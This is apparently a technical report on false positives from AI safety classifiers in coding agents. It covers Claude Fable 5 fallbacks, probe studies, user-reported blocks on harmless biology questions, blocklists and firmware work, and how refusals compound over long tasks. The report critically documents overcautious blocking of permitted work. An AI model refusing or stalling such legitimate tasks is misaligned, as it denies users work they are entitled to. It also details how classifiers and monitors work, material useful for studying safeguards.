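Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. That comparison is generous because the original 0.38% came from a system with a different constitution and counted conversations rather than single queries. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier did alone, and its main advantages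 are that it needs less computing and resists attacks better.

None of these figures measures agent traffic alone. Production traffic for Sonnet 4.5 may well have included agent work, but Cunningham and colleagues do not separate it from chat. They used WildChat to set the thresholds for their experiments, and when they compared probes with other classifiers, they cut the test conversations to at most 20,000 tokens. Anthropic's simulated session, a small login fix, had nearly reached that length by its last request. The classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the rates are weak evidence about cybersecurity, where Anthropic has set a wide margin.

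### Fable 5's checks cover everything the model reads

Anthropic's current checks "review everything the model reads, not just your latest message", according to its page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. That includes memory, files, web search results and content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services. The page also covers Fable 5.1, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* repeats the statement for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

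This confirms that material an agent reads can trigger a safety classifier, but it doesn't explain why harmless material does. The safety margin is one confirmed reason. Three other explanations are plausible, though some have stronger evidence than others.

### Mentioning a hazard and asking for help with it

A text can mention a hazard without being a request for help with it. A security advisory describes a flaw so that people can fix it, an antivirus log lists the malware the program removed, and a paper on vaccines discusses a dangerous virus. An agent may have to read any of these, which might use much the same words as a person's question on the same subject.

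Anthropic distinguishes between tasks that can put the same code in the context. It treats reverse engineering malware as benign but prohibits debugging it. For riskier kinds of security work, such as penetration testing, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization, which a classifier can't determine from the code.

Some checks don't make the distinction at their first stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's cascade starts with a classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology, and leaves the finer judgement to a second stage. Anthropic's first stage is designed to detect attacks rather than topics, but its probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

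The best measurements come from Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They checked only the input. The table gives false-positive rates for four of their classifiers on four kinds of harmless prompt:

| Classifier | Short coding prompts | Coding prompts with whole code repositories | Security questions that resemble attacks | Security conversations that resemble attacks |
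|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 19.67% |
| The probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 16.78% | 75.41% |
| Probe that adds up peak scores, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 6.04% | 9.84% |

One of the security questions is about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exploited a known software flaw. The chosen probe flagged such questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged them 47 times as often. A vendor has therefore confirmed that harmless text about attacks causes far more false alarms than other harmless text. But the test used questions and conversations, so extending the result to a file that nobody asked about requires a modest inference.

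Google DeepMind considers occasional false alarms on harmless security questions acceptable, so its overall error score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as much as one on such a question. That weighting is reasonable for a service where few people discuss security, but it suits a security team badly because much of what the team's agent reads may resemble an attack.

### Long logs and short training examples

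Kramár and colleagues also confirm that probes trained on short texts can fail on long ones. Their long test prompts joined coding requests to whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Of the published tests, this one comes closest to an agent's context, though few agents read that much at once. The last probe in the table flagged about 1% of short coding prompts and 82% of long ones.

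Much of this is explained by how the probe combines its token scores. The probe has 20 sets of weights, called heads. It adds up the highest score each head gives anywhere in the text, so every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. As a rough illustration, suppose one harmless token in a million sets off a classifier, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt would then trigger it 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

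The chosen probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which kept its rate on long prompts to 1.23%. Training another kind of probe on long texts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Developers therefore have a financial reason to train on short examples, even if customers will run the model on long ones.

Fable 5's checks may have the same weakness. This is an inference from Anthropic's published probe, which uses a moving average, as does the linear probe whose rate rose from about 1% to 13.55%. But Anthropic trains its probe differently and combines it with a second classifier, so the 13.55% figure may not apply to it.

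Apart from its length, a server log or the output of a vulnerability scan doesn't look much like the questions and answers that a model writes from a constitution. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data "more representative of production traffic" could produce better classifiers, which implies that their own data was not fully representative. They do not mention logs or tool results.

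### Requests and quotations without source labels

Suppose an incident report quotes an attacker telling an accomplice to delete a company's backups. If a user typed that sentence to an agent, it would be a request, but in the report it is evidence that the agent may have been asked to summarise. Because the words are identical, a classifier needs information about where they came from. A source label would mark each piece of text as coming from the user, the developer, the model or a tool. Without one, the classifier has to infer the source from the surrounding text, which may be thousands of tokens of other people's writing.

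No vendor has confirmed that missing source labels cause false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues describe each training example as an exchange between a user and an AI assistant, with a single label for the whole exchange. That is consistent with a classifier that distinguishes only two parties, but it doesn't establish how the system presents tool results. Anthropic's API puts each tool result in a block of its own type, but Anthropic has not disclosed whether its classifiers receive those types. For Opus 5, Anthropic says it is "factoring in a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives, but those signals concern the account rather than the source of a passage.

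A probe might be better at telling a request from a quotation. It works on the activations of the main model, which receives the conversation with its structure intact and has to distinguish instructions from data to do its job. Those activations could contain the difference, but Cunningham and colleagues report no test of whether the probe learns to detect it.

### Filters with a narrower scope

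Some safety classifiers check only part of a conversation. Llama Guard, an openly available classifier from Meta, has separate modes for prompts and responses. A developer can use it to check only what the model writes, but then it won't stop a harmful request before the model starts to answer.

Google Cloud, which hosts Claude for its own customers, runs a much narrower check. *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material that filters only the images in requests, not the model's output. Logs, licences and source files therefore can't trigger it. But it runs in addition to the filters that Anthropic ships with its models, and any text an agent reads on Google Cloud can still trigger those.

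## Reported cases of read material triggering a safety classifier

When a classifier stops a task, the user cannot see which text triggered it and has to infer this from what was in the context. Most published diagnoses are therefore users' inferences, and some are much better supported than others.

### A fallback on "hello!"

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Mike Famulare filed a bug report on GitHub. Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that nearly every Claude Code session on his account switched on its first turn to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic calls this a fallback, in which a classifier blocks a request and a less capable model answers it. In one session Famulare had typed only "hello!", and he noted that the context contained no project code, tool calls or files. The technology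 news site The Register quoted the report in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026).

*Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells code review, reports that Famulare saw the fallback in six sessions in a row. He concluded that the classifier was scoring the system prompt, the tool definitions and the names of his MCP servers, all of which Claude Code sends with every request. One server was named IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections. An epidemiologist would recognise this as a source of health statistics, but the name is plainly about disease, and Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology blocked.

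*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* (undated) describes an independent test that sent exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The classifier blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Those requests presumably also included Claude Code's own system prompt and built-in tools, so these probably weren't enough to cause a block. Something particular to Famulare's set-up must have caused the block there, most likely the MCP servers. Disconnecting the disease server and typing "hello!" again would have tested this directly, but Hyrax mentions no such experiment.

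Another block reported that day, also after a greeting, may have had a different cause. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) describes a developer who typed "hi" in Claude Code. Fable 5 returned the greeting before the classifier fired and switched the conversation to Opus 4.8. Several other users reproduced this. Famulare blamed a check on the input, but a block that follows the model's greeting looks more like the work of an exchange classifier, which keeps scoring as the model writes. We don't know which tools these users had connected, so we can't tell whether their contexts also contained something about biology.

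Anthropic told The Register that it had made the safeguards too strict and was working to reduce false positives for biological research. This confirms the general problem but not Famulare's diagnosis. But Anthropic accepts the mechanism he proposed, since its documentation warns about tool descriptions.

### Blocklists, firmware and system audits

Reports about Claude Code were common before Fable 5, and many concern cybersecurity. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), an independent guide for users, collects several from GitHub. In one, a user was auditing a system with routine commands, one of which printed a 17,000-line blocklist into the session. A blocklist names things a computer should refuse to deal with, such as malicious websites. The guide attributes the policy block to this single tool result.

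The explanation is plausible. A blocklist protects a computer, but every line can name something harmful, so it is an extreme case of text that mentions hazards without asking for help with them. At five tokens per line, the file's 17,000 lines would also come to 85,000 tokens, and Kramár and colleagues found that some probes give far more false alarms on long text. But the diagnosis is the user's, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. The guide recommends printing only the first 200 lines of such a file, but it doesn't report whether the same session passed with 200 lines and failed with 17,000, which would be good evidence for the diagnosis.

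Another user was installing firmware, a device's built-in software, on circuit boards. The job included setting eFuses, switches in a chip that can change only once. Manufacturers use them to store keys and to make a device reject unsigned software. A third user was hardening their own software against attack. According to the guide, such sessions fill with security terms until an ordinary message like "flash the remaining boards" triggers the classifier.

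The theory that terms accumulate until they trigger the classifier is different from the blocklist theory and has weaker support. The guide's main evidence is that after one block, even a message such as "ok" triggers another. As Bricken and colleagues explain, refused content stays in the conversation history, so a single offending item would produce the same pattern. Evidence for accumulation would have to show that no single item in the context triggers the classifier but that all of them together do. The guide's author also sells a monthly digest about these failures, which is a reason to treat the guide's confident tone with some caution.

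According to the guide, users also report that work blocked on Opus models passes more often on Sonnet, a less capable line of Claude models. If the context is the same in both cases, the difference lies in the models or in the classifiers that Anthropic attaches to them.

Other reports contain less detail. clawdbytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026) summarises a discussion that began on 26 April 2026 on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. A user who was having Claude Code audit Firefox browser settings reported a block on running a script to print its help text. The settings came from arkenfox, a project that makes Firefox more private, so the context may well have contained security vocabulary. The user called the blocks "totally random" and said they began with the arrival of Claude Opus 4.7.

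In Cursor, the user who couldn't change a flag from true to false reported the same block on a request to write "Hello, world!". According to the thread *Claude opus 4.7*, the error became more frequent even when the user repeated exactly the same prompt. Because the prompt did not change, it is a poor explanation for the increase. If the user repeated it within one conversation, the growing context could be the cause. A change to the classifier during those days would also fit.

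### Gemini 3 and a codebase of 300,000 tokens

The most detailed Gemini case is *[Bug Report] Immediate "Content Not Permitted" Error on 300k Token Codebase Input*, a post on Google's developer forum. The user gave preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash about 300,000 tokens of unreleased code, below the models' limit of one million. Google AI Studio returned "Content not permitted" within two to three seconds whatever the user asked, including "Explain the architecture".

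The user had ruled out some causes. The user had written all of the code, which contained no passwords or personal data, and the account was well below its usage limits. All the adjustable safety settings were at "Block None", so the block came either from a check that those settings do not control or from a fault that produced a misleading message.

Because the rejection came quickly, the user inferred that a filter had checked the input before the model wrote anything. Someone who replied on the forum agreed and proposed two triggers, code that resembles malware and text that resembles copyrighted work. If the second was the trigger, the filter was a recitation check rather than a safety classifier. Google did not confirm any of this in the thread.

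The reply also suggested uploading the code in three parts, which is a good way to look for the cause. If one file is responsible, the part that contains it should fail and the others should pass. Halving the failing part eight times would reduce 300,000 tokens to about 1,200, roughly the size of a single file. If every part passes, the trigger is more likely to be the length of the input or a combination of files. The user did not post a result.

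An older report about Gemini is harder to interpret. In July 2025, a Cursor user asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse a simple CSV file in a project about financial order books. The user reports in *Gemini 2.5 Pro errors out* getting a message that the provider had refused the request "based on the content". The error was intermittent, and other models handled the same work. The user blamed Google's safety filter, but a recitation check could equally explain the message.

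### False cybersecurity flags in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has had similar trouble. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated highly capable in cybersecurity, and added classifiers to detect signs of cyberattacks. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, flagged requests go to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI warned that the measures might affect developers and security professionals "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers".

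Users noticed that the model had switched before they knew why. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user describes a GPT-5.3-Codex session on 12 February that suddenly slowed down and felt different. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The log proves the switch but doesn't record the reason. On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and quoted a plan to notify people when Codex reroutes them.

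The blog gives examples from Codex's public issue tracker. In April 2026 the classifier flagged a user who was reorganising the user interface of their own program and had typed nothing about security. An OpenAI collaborator replied, "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier", but did not identify the cause. If the typed requests had nothing to do with security, the code Codex had read is a likely cause. Another user was working on a desktop program for downloading videos, which used a file of the user's own browser cookies. Cookies can keep a person logged in to a website, so code that reads them can resemble code that steals them. A third user was preparing a machine-learning competition entry, which has no obvious connection with security.

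A later post on the same blog, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), adds cases from the summer, including repeated interruptions to ordinary maintenance of a local code repository. It attributes them to words such as "token" and "payload", which are common both in web development and in descriptions of attacks. This is a reasonable guess, but the post reports no experiment that separates the effect of the user's words from that of the files' contents. According to its API documentation, OpenAI acts when suspicious activity in an organisation's traffic exceeds a threshold. If Codex works similarly, several earlier requests may have contributed to a block, and the latest file may have had little to do with it.

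OpenAI did confirm the cause of one Codex failure, but it involved a different check. Guardian is a second AI agent that reviews the actions Codex proposes. On 9 July 2026, a new version of Codex gave Guardian new instructions. According to the blog, Guardian then mistook sending code to the user's own private repository for data theft. Four days later, OpenAI restored the old instructions and attributed the problem in its release note to "a prompting regression", meaning that the new instructions had made the reviewer worse. The note confirms the cause only in general terms and doesn't list the actions Guardian misjudged. Because Guardian was reacting to a proposed action, this case is not evidence about read material, but it does show that a vendor can introduce many false alarms overnight without any change in what its users do.

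### Thirty complaints a month

The Register counted GitHub complaints about Claude Code refusals and found that they rose from two or three a month in mid-2025 to more than 30 in April 2026, according to the guide that describes the blocklist case. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* summarises the same coverage and links the increase to an updated classifier in Opus 4.7. The complaints concerned ordinary software development, structural biology, cybersecurity teaching material and prompts in Russian.

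A count of complaints is not a false-positive rate because it has no denominator. Three quantities determine it:

- complaints = harmless requests × false-positive rate × share of false alarms that someone reports

If people made ten times as many requests, complaints would rise tenfold with no change in the classifier. The share of affected people who report a problem can also change. People who read about a problem in the news are more likely to report it themselves. Others give up, or comment on an existing report as the guide advises, and a count of reports would miss their cases. The false-positive rate may well have risen in April, since several users independently said their trouble began with Opus 4.7. But we can't calculate by how much, and 30 reports could come from a very small fraction of all sessions.

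### Anthropic's 5% and an exam test's 36%

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". This figure counts every session in which a classifier fired, rightly or wrongly. If it is correct, false alarms occur in less than 5% of all sessions. The share could be much lower, though the conservative settings make it likely that many of the alarms were false.

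The rate per session also depends on session length, which can range from one question to hundreds of requests. If each request has the same independent chance of triggering a classifier, a 5% rate for sessions of 50 requests corresponds to about 0.1% per request, and a session of 500 requests would have a 40% chance of at least one alarm. The average also doesn't show differences between users. Famulare's rate was close to 100%, and the average could still be below 5% if a few people had the same experience and most never saw a fallback.

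The independent test measured something else. Its author took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions for testing language models, using the first 15 in each of eight subjects. Each question went to Fable 5 in a fresh Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script sorted the outcomes into answers and policy errors, so no one had to judge whether a reply counted as a refusal. Opus 4.8 received the same questions in the same way and answered all of them. Fable 5's results were:

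| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 | 0% |
| Philosophy | 0 | 0% |
| Econometrics | 0 | 0% |
| High-school biology | 15 | 100% |
| College chemistry | 9 | 60% |
| College medicine | 8 | 53% |
| Virology | 11 | 73% |
| Computer security | 0 | 0% |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 | 36% |

One blocked question is about what happens to a population of giraffes when a change in the environment favours the tallest. Another is a textbook chemistry question about how many phases can coexist in a mixture of three components.

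The overall figure of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Half the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, and the classifier blocked 72% of those. If such questions made up 5% of someone's requests, the same classifier would block about 3.6% of their requests. The test result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's figure.

The test's author considers it a misfire that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology. The difference is four questions, which is too few to show that the classifier is more likely to block easy biology. These blocks were also largely intentional rather than failures of training, given how broadly Anthropic had set the classifier at launch. They are still false positives in the ordinary sense, because nobody could do harm with the giraffe question.

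The zero for computer security is more informative for coding agents. Programmers were reporting blocks on firmware, system audits and their own code, yet the classifier let through every exam question about security. The test's author suggests that either the cybersecurity classifier looks for code and practical operations instead of concepts, or Anthropic had calibrated it better. The reports from programmers favour the first explanation. If it is right, a test with typed questions will underestimate how often agents are blocked, because an agent's context consists largely of code, commands and their output. However, the sample was only 15 questions, and a classifier that blocked 18% of such questions would still block none of the 15 about one time in twenty.

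The test measures how the classifier treats harmless questions on a sensitive subject, since none of the questions came from a file or a web page. No published test does the same for harmless files. Such a test would be simple to design. It would add files on different subjects to a fixed, harmless request and record how often the classifier fires.

Fable 5's safeguards also interfered with the work of people who were testing other things. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not evaluate the model fully because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. When prompts were passed on, the score partly reflects the performance of Opus 4.8, the weaker model.

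### How Anthropic retrained the biology classifier

Complaints about the biology classifier continued through the summer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task because of a harmless request. Anthropic replaced the classifier in early August 2026.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then generated new training data from the constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

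Of every 100 biology requests that used to fall back under the old classifier, about 85 now go through. If the new classifier catches as much dangerous content as the old one, at least those 85 were requests that Anthropic itself now considers acceptable. The true share of false positives was probably higher, since the company acknowledges that the new classifier still has a safety margin and blocks some low-risk requests.

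The change helps most with everyday questions about health, biology lessons and clinical work. Fable 5 still falls back when the topic is virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet suitable for professional biology research or drug development. The new rules might well have prevented Famulare's fallback on "hello!", because a server of disease statistics has little to do with laboratory work. But Anthropic describes the improvement in terms of the questions people ask and does not say whether the new training data includes tool definitions or files.

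### Why coding agents may benefit less

An 85% drop in biology fallbacks is not an 85% drop in all fallbacks. If nothing else changes:

- fall in all fallbacks = 0.85 × biology's share of fallbacks before the change

Suppose biology causes 80% of the fallbacks in a chat service and 20% of those in a coding agent. Retraining that removes 85% of biology fallbacks would then remove 68% of all fallbacks in the chat service and 17% in the coding agent. These shares are only an illustration, but some gap is likely, for two possible reasons.

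There is fairly good evidence that coding triggers the cybersecurity classifier more often, and the retraining did not change that classifier. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users to "expect high fallback rates" in cybersecurity, even though the model can help with routine tasks. Its billing rule for refusals also suggests more false positives there. Most complaints from users of coding agents concern security-related work, such as firmware and system audits.

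The other possible reason is that agents read more. If new rules written around people's questions work less well on files and tool definitions, biology fallbacks would persist in a coding agent after mostly disappearing from chat. Famulare's case makes this plausible, but it predates the retraining, so it can't show that the problem remained afterwards.

The two explanations can both be true. In the blocklist case, for example, the agent was reading the material and the block was for cybersecurity. If only the mix of subjects matters, biology fallbacks should have fallen by about 85% in both Claude Code and chat. If read material matters too, they should have fallen by less in Claude Code. Anthropic could check this in its own records, since its classifiers attach a category to most refusals. Its 85% figure covers all its products together, so for now the larger share of cybersecurity blocks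 is the better-supported explanation.

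## What one false positive does to a long task

A filter that rarely misfires can still interrupt a large share of long tasks, because it checks an agent's work at every step. Depending on how the system responds to a false positive, the agent may lose a single step, the task may end, or a weaker model may take over the rest.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a filter flags each harmless request with probability p, independently of the others. All n requests in a task get through with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

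- chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a task of 200 requests has an 18% risk of at least one false alarm. When the rate is low, the risk depends almost entirely on the rate multiplied by the number of requests, so a task of 2,000 requests needs a rate of 0.01% to keep the risk at 18%. To bring the risk for the 200-request task below 1%, the provider would have to flag no more than about one harmless request in 20,000.

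If the user has to start the task again after every alarm, the average number of requests needed to finish it is:

- expected requests = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) ÷ p

If each request has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, and each false positive forces the task to restart, a 200-request task takes about 222 requests on average, a tolerable 11% increase. A 2,000-request task takes about 6,400, more than three times its length.

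### One correct flag in a hundred

The rarer harmful requests are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Take a million requests, ten of them harmful, and a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will flag about ten harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful and t the share of those that the classifier catches:

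- share of flags that are right = bt ÷ (bt + (1 − b)p)

If agents sent the million requests in 5,000 tasks of 200 requests each, about 900 tasks would have at least one false alarm, and at most ten would contain anything harmful. The false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%, for half the flags to be right.

Running this classifier could still be worthwhile if one correct flag prevents more harm than 100 false alarms cause. That is easy to argue for biological weapons and harder for minor computer crime. A provider can also tolerate more false alarms if each one disrupts the user less. Anthropic followed this logic when it launched Fable 5. According to Bricken and colleagues, falling back to Opus 4.8 on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity let the company release the model's other abilities sooner.

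### Why alarms come in runs

An agent's requests overlap heavily, so the assumption of independence, which suits unrelated chat questions, doesn't hold for them. The request at step 51 contains nearly everything in the request at step 50, so a passage that triggered the classifier once is still there and can trigger it again. A large language model's activations at a given word depend only on that word and the text before it. As long as the earlier text stays the same, a probe that scores the passage again should therefore give it almost the same score.

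A simple model makes the difference visible. Suppose every step adds one new passage to the context, one passage in a thousand triggers the classifier, and the classifier then blocks every request that contains it. The chance that a 200-step task runs into trouble is still 18%, but the number of blocked requests is much higher:

- expected blocked requests = n − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^n) ÷ p

After the first false positive, every later request is blocked, so an affected task loses 104 of its 200 requests on average. Averaged over all tasks, the loss is about 19 requests per task, compared with 0.2 if the false positives were independent.

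Repeated false alarms within a task also make published error rates hard to interpret. If a classifier wrongly refuses 0.1% of requests and each task makes 200 requests, there is on average one false refusal per five tasks. These refusals affect 18% of tasks if they are scattered at random, but only 2% if each affected task produces ten before the user gives up. Cunningham and colleagues measured a 0.05% refusal rate on Sonnet 4.5's traffic, but we can't convert that into a share of affected tasks without knowing how the refusals cluster.

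### Sessions that stay blocked

In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic told developers that refusals would continue unless they removed or changed the refused turn. The API sent no message explaining the refusal, so the developer also had to write one for the user.

Removing the refused turn is a reasonable instruction in chat, where that turn is usually the question the person has just typed. In an agent's session, the trigger may be a tool result from several steps earlier, and removing the latest turn would leave it in place. Removing the right tool result also removes the file's contents from the model's context. If the model needs the file, it will probably open it again and bring back the same passage.

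Users describe sessions that never recover. *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, an independent guide from June 2026, reports that after the first block even "hi" sets off another, as "ok" did in the earlier reports about cybersecurity blocks. The guide, which cites four GitHub reports, says that users' vocabulary is not the cause and that rephrasing won't help. Its evidence is that the blocks also hit ordinary edits and a simple command to check a repository's state. This is good evidence that the latest message wasn't the trigger, but the files, tool results or tool definitions in the context could still have contained security terms.

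According to the guide, a user's chance of recovering depends on where the text that triggered the block is stored. If it is in the conversation, starting a new session removes it, along with everything the agent had learned about the task. If it is in material that the program loads every time, such as the MCP server names that Famulare suspected, the filter will block the first message of a new session too, and the user has to find the item and disconnect it.

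Anthropic now recommends sending the refused request to a different model. On its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic also suggests editing the previous message, which it says often helps. For an agent, editing that message will work only if it contains the trigger.

### How a fallback begins

A fallback starts with the refusal itself. Besides the stop reason, the response names a policy category and gives a short explanation. At Fable 5's launch the API had three categories, and Anthropic now lists five:

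- cyber: the request could enable harm such as malware
- bio: it could enable biological harm
- frontier_llm: it could help develop competing AI models
- reasoning_extraction: it asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning
- general_harms: it falls under another part of the usage policy

In Anthropic's documented example, the explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm". From this, the developer learns what type of harm was flagged, but not which of perhaps a hundred files and tool results triggered the filter.

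Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, automatically switch to another model after a refusal unless the user turns this off. Biology requests that Fable refuses currently go to Opus 5, and refused requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Developers who use the API have to ask for fallback in each request. They can either let Anthropic choose a model based on the category or list up to three models for the API to try in order.

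Anthropic has no recommended fallback model for the reasoning_extraction category. If a tool with a field named "reasoning" triggers that category, an agent that relies on Anthropic's choice of model will stop even though fallback is on. The developer then has to find the wording that triggered it and change it.

The fallback model receives the same request, including the passage that triggered the filter. It is more likely to answer because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to that model's capability. But it has its own classifiers, and if every model in the list refuses, the developer gets the last refusal. The API also returns a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit for that model. A company with many agents therefore needs spare capacity on a model it may rarely use.

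### Partial output and unfinished tool calls

If the refusal comes before any output, the fallback model answers instead. A refusal partway through the output is more complicated. Suppose an agent has written "I'll update the firewall rules" and is halfway through the tool call that edits the file when the classifier fires.

If the response is streaming, the API keeps the text written so far and inserts a marker where the models change, and the fallback model continues from there. The fallback model doesn't receive the unfinished tool call, so it has to write the call from the beginning. The developer's program must also delete the unfinished call from the history before the next request. If the response isn't streaming, the API drops the partial text too, and the fallback model starts the answer again.

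The firewall file is undamaged because no program ran the unfinished call, but the effects of earlier steps remain. If an agent stops after renaming a function in 12 of the 20 files that use it, the software may not run until someone finishes or undoes the renaming. With a fallback, another model can finish it.

After a fallback from Fable 5.1, Opus can see which files the agent opened, what it changed and what it told the user, but not the reasoning behind those steps. Claude models write out their reasoning before they act, and the API keeps it in separate blocks. Only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a restricted model from the same family, can read Fable 5.1's blocks. The API removes them for any other model. If the plan for the remaining work was only in the reasoning, Opus has to reconstruct it.

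### Sticky routing and subagents

After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered, as long as those requests still enable fallback. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. For about an hour, the API stores the model's name and a hash of the conversation so far, from which the text can't be recovered. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

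Sticky routing avoids a string of predictable refusals, but it lets one false positive move the rest of a task to a weaker model. In the simple model above, only one passage in a thousand triggers the classifier, yet more than 9% of all requests would go to the fallback model if the routing lasted until the end of each task.

Anthropic describes sticky routing as "best-effort" and warns that the API may try the requested model again at any time. A task lasting several hours could therefore move between models. When the hour runs out, the API tries Fable again, and a passage still in the context can trigger another fallback. If the agent program has replaced old material with a summary by then, as many do when the context fills up, Fable may be able to resume.

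When a classifier refuses a subagent's request in Claude Code, only that subagent moves to Opus, and the rest of the session continues on Fable. This can limit the damage. If a subagent reads an alarming log and returns a harmless two-line summary, the log never enters the main agent's context. But the main agent may then rely on the summary without any sign that Opus, the weaker model, wrote it.

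Developers who build their own agents must set up fallback separately for each subagent, because the setting doesn't carry over to model calls made inside a tool. If they forget, a subagent's flagged request ends in a refusal. Since a refusal arrives as a successful response, careless code could pass an empty result to the main agent as if the subagent had found nothing. One turn can also produce several refusals, one from the main agent and others from its subagents, so Anthropic advises developers to budget retries per request rather than per turn.

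### What refusals and retries cost

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic didn't charge for requests refused before any output. It now charges for them in some categories, including biology, to disrupt people who try to get around its safeguards at scale. The charge also applies to biologists whose requests are refused by mistake.

If a refusal comes after output has begun, Anthropic charges for the whole input and the output up to that point, whatever the refusal's category. It charges separately for the fallback model's answer. This is a small sum for a chat question, but late in a long task the input may be 100,000 tokens or more. Every attempt, including a refused one, also counts towards the customer's usage limits.

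Switching models could raise the price further because of caching. Providers store the processed form of a context so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it at every step. According to Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price to read stored text, and 125% or 200% to store it, depending on how long it is kept. The fallback model can't use the first model's stored text, so with a 100,000-token context, the first request after a switch would cost the same as 125,000 ordinary input tokens at the lower storage rate, instead of 10,000.

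Anthropic refunds this difference through a "fallback credit". The API applies it automatically when it handles the fallback itself. A developer who writes the retry has to send back a token from the refusal with an otherwise unchanged request. At launch, the token was valid for five minutes. AWS, Amazon's cloud, requires developers to switch on the feature in the original request, before any refusal, as well as in the retry. Refusals by Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, don't qualify for the credit.

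An agent program gets the worst result when it keeps retrying on the same model. If a biology false positive stops a 100,000-token request and the program resends it ten times, Anthropic will charge for another million input tokens, though mostly at the lower price for cached text. The retries would probably all fail, since the passage hasn't changed.

### What fallback saves and what it hides

Automatic fallback to another model is most valuable when a task runs unattended. An agent left working overnight may finish the task instead of stopping at a refusal shortly after midnight. If the user turns off automatic switching, the task pauses, and the user can edit the message or choose another model. That suits someone who is at the keyboard and wants a particular model, but it halts an unattended task. Some systems instead return the denial to the agent so that the original model can try another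 approach.

How much capability is lost depends on the work that remains. Opus 4.8 can probably rename variables as well as Fable 5 can. But if the user chose Fable for a difficult redesign, a false positive on a harmless log may leave the hardest part to Opus, a model the user had decided against.

Fallback also makes it harder to establish which model did what. The response names the model that answered, and a marker shows where the models changed. Under sticky routing, later responses lack this marker because no model refused those requests. The usage record still lists the fallback, and Bricken and colleagues call that record the reliable place to check. A company that records only the model it requested will attribute Opus's work, including its mistakes, to Fable.

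Independent testers had this problem soon after Fable 5's release. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code noted the change of model only in its logs, so testers had to search them to separate the two models' work. Some then tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored the service as a customer would experience it, with refusals and fallbacks included. Both approaches are legitimate. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lets testers name the fallback models for each test, so they can choose between the two approaches in advance.

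Anthropic recommends that developers log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and set an alert for when the two counts differ.

### Verified access for security work

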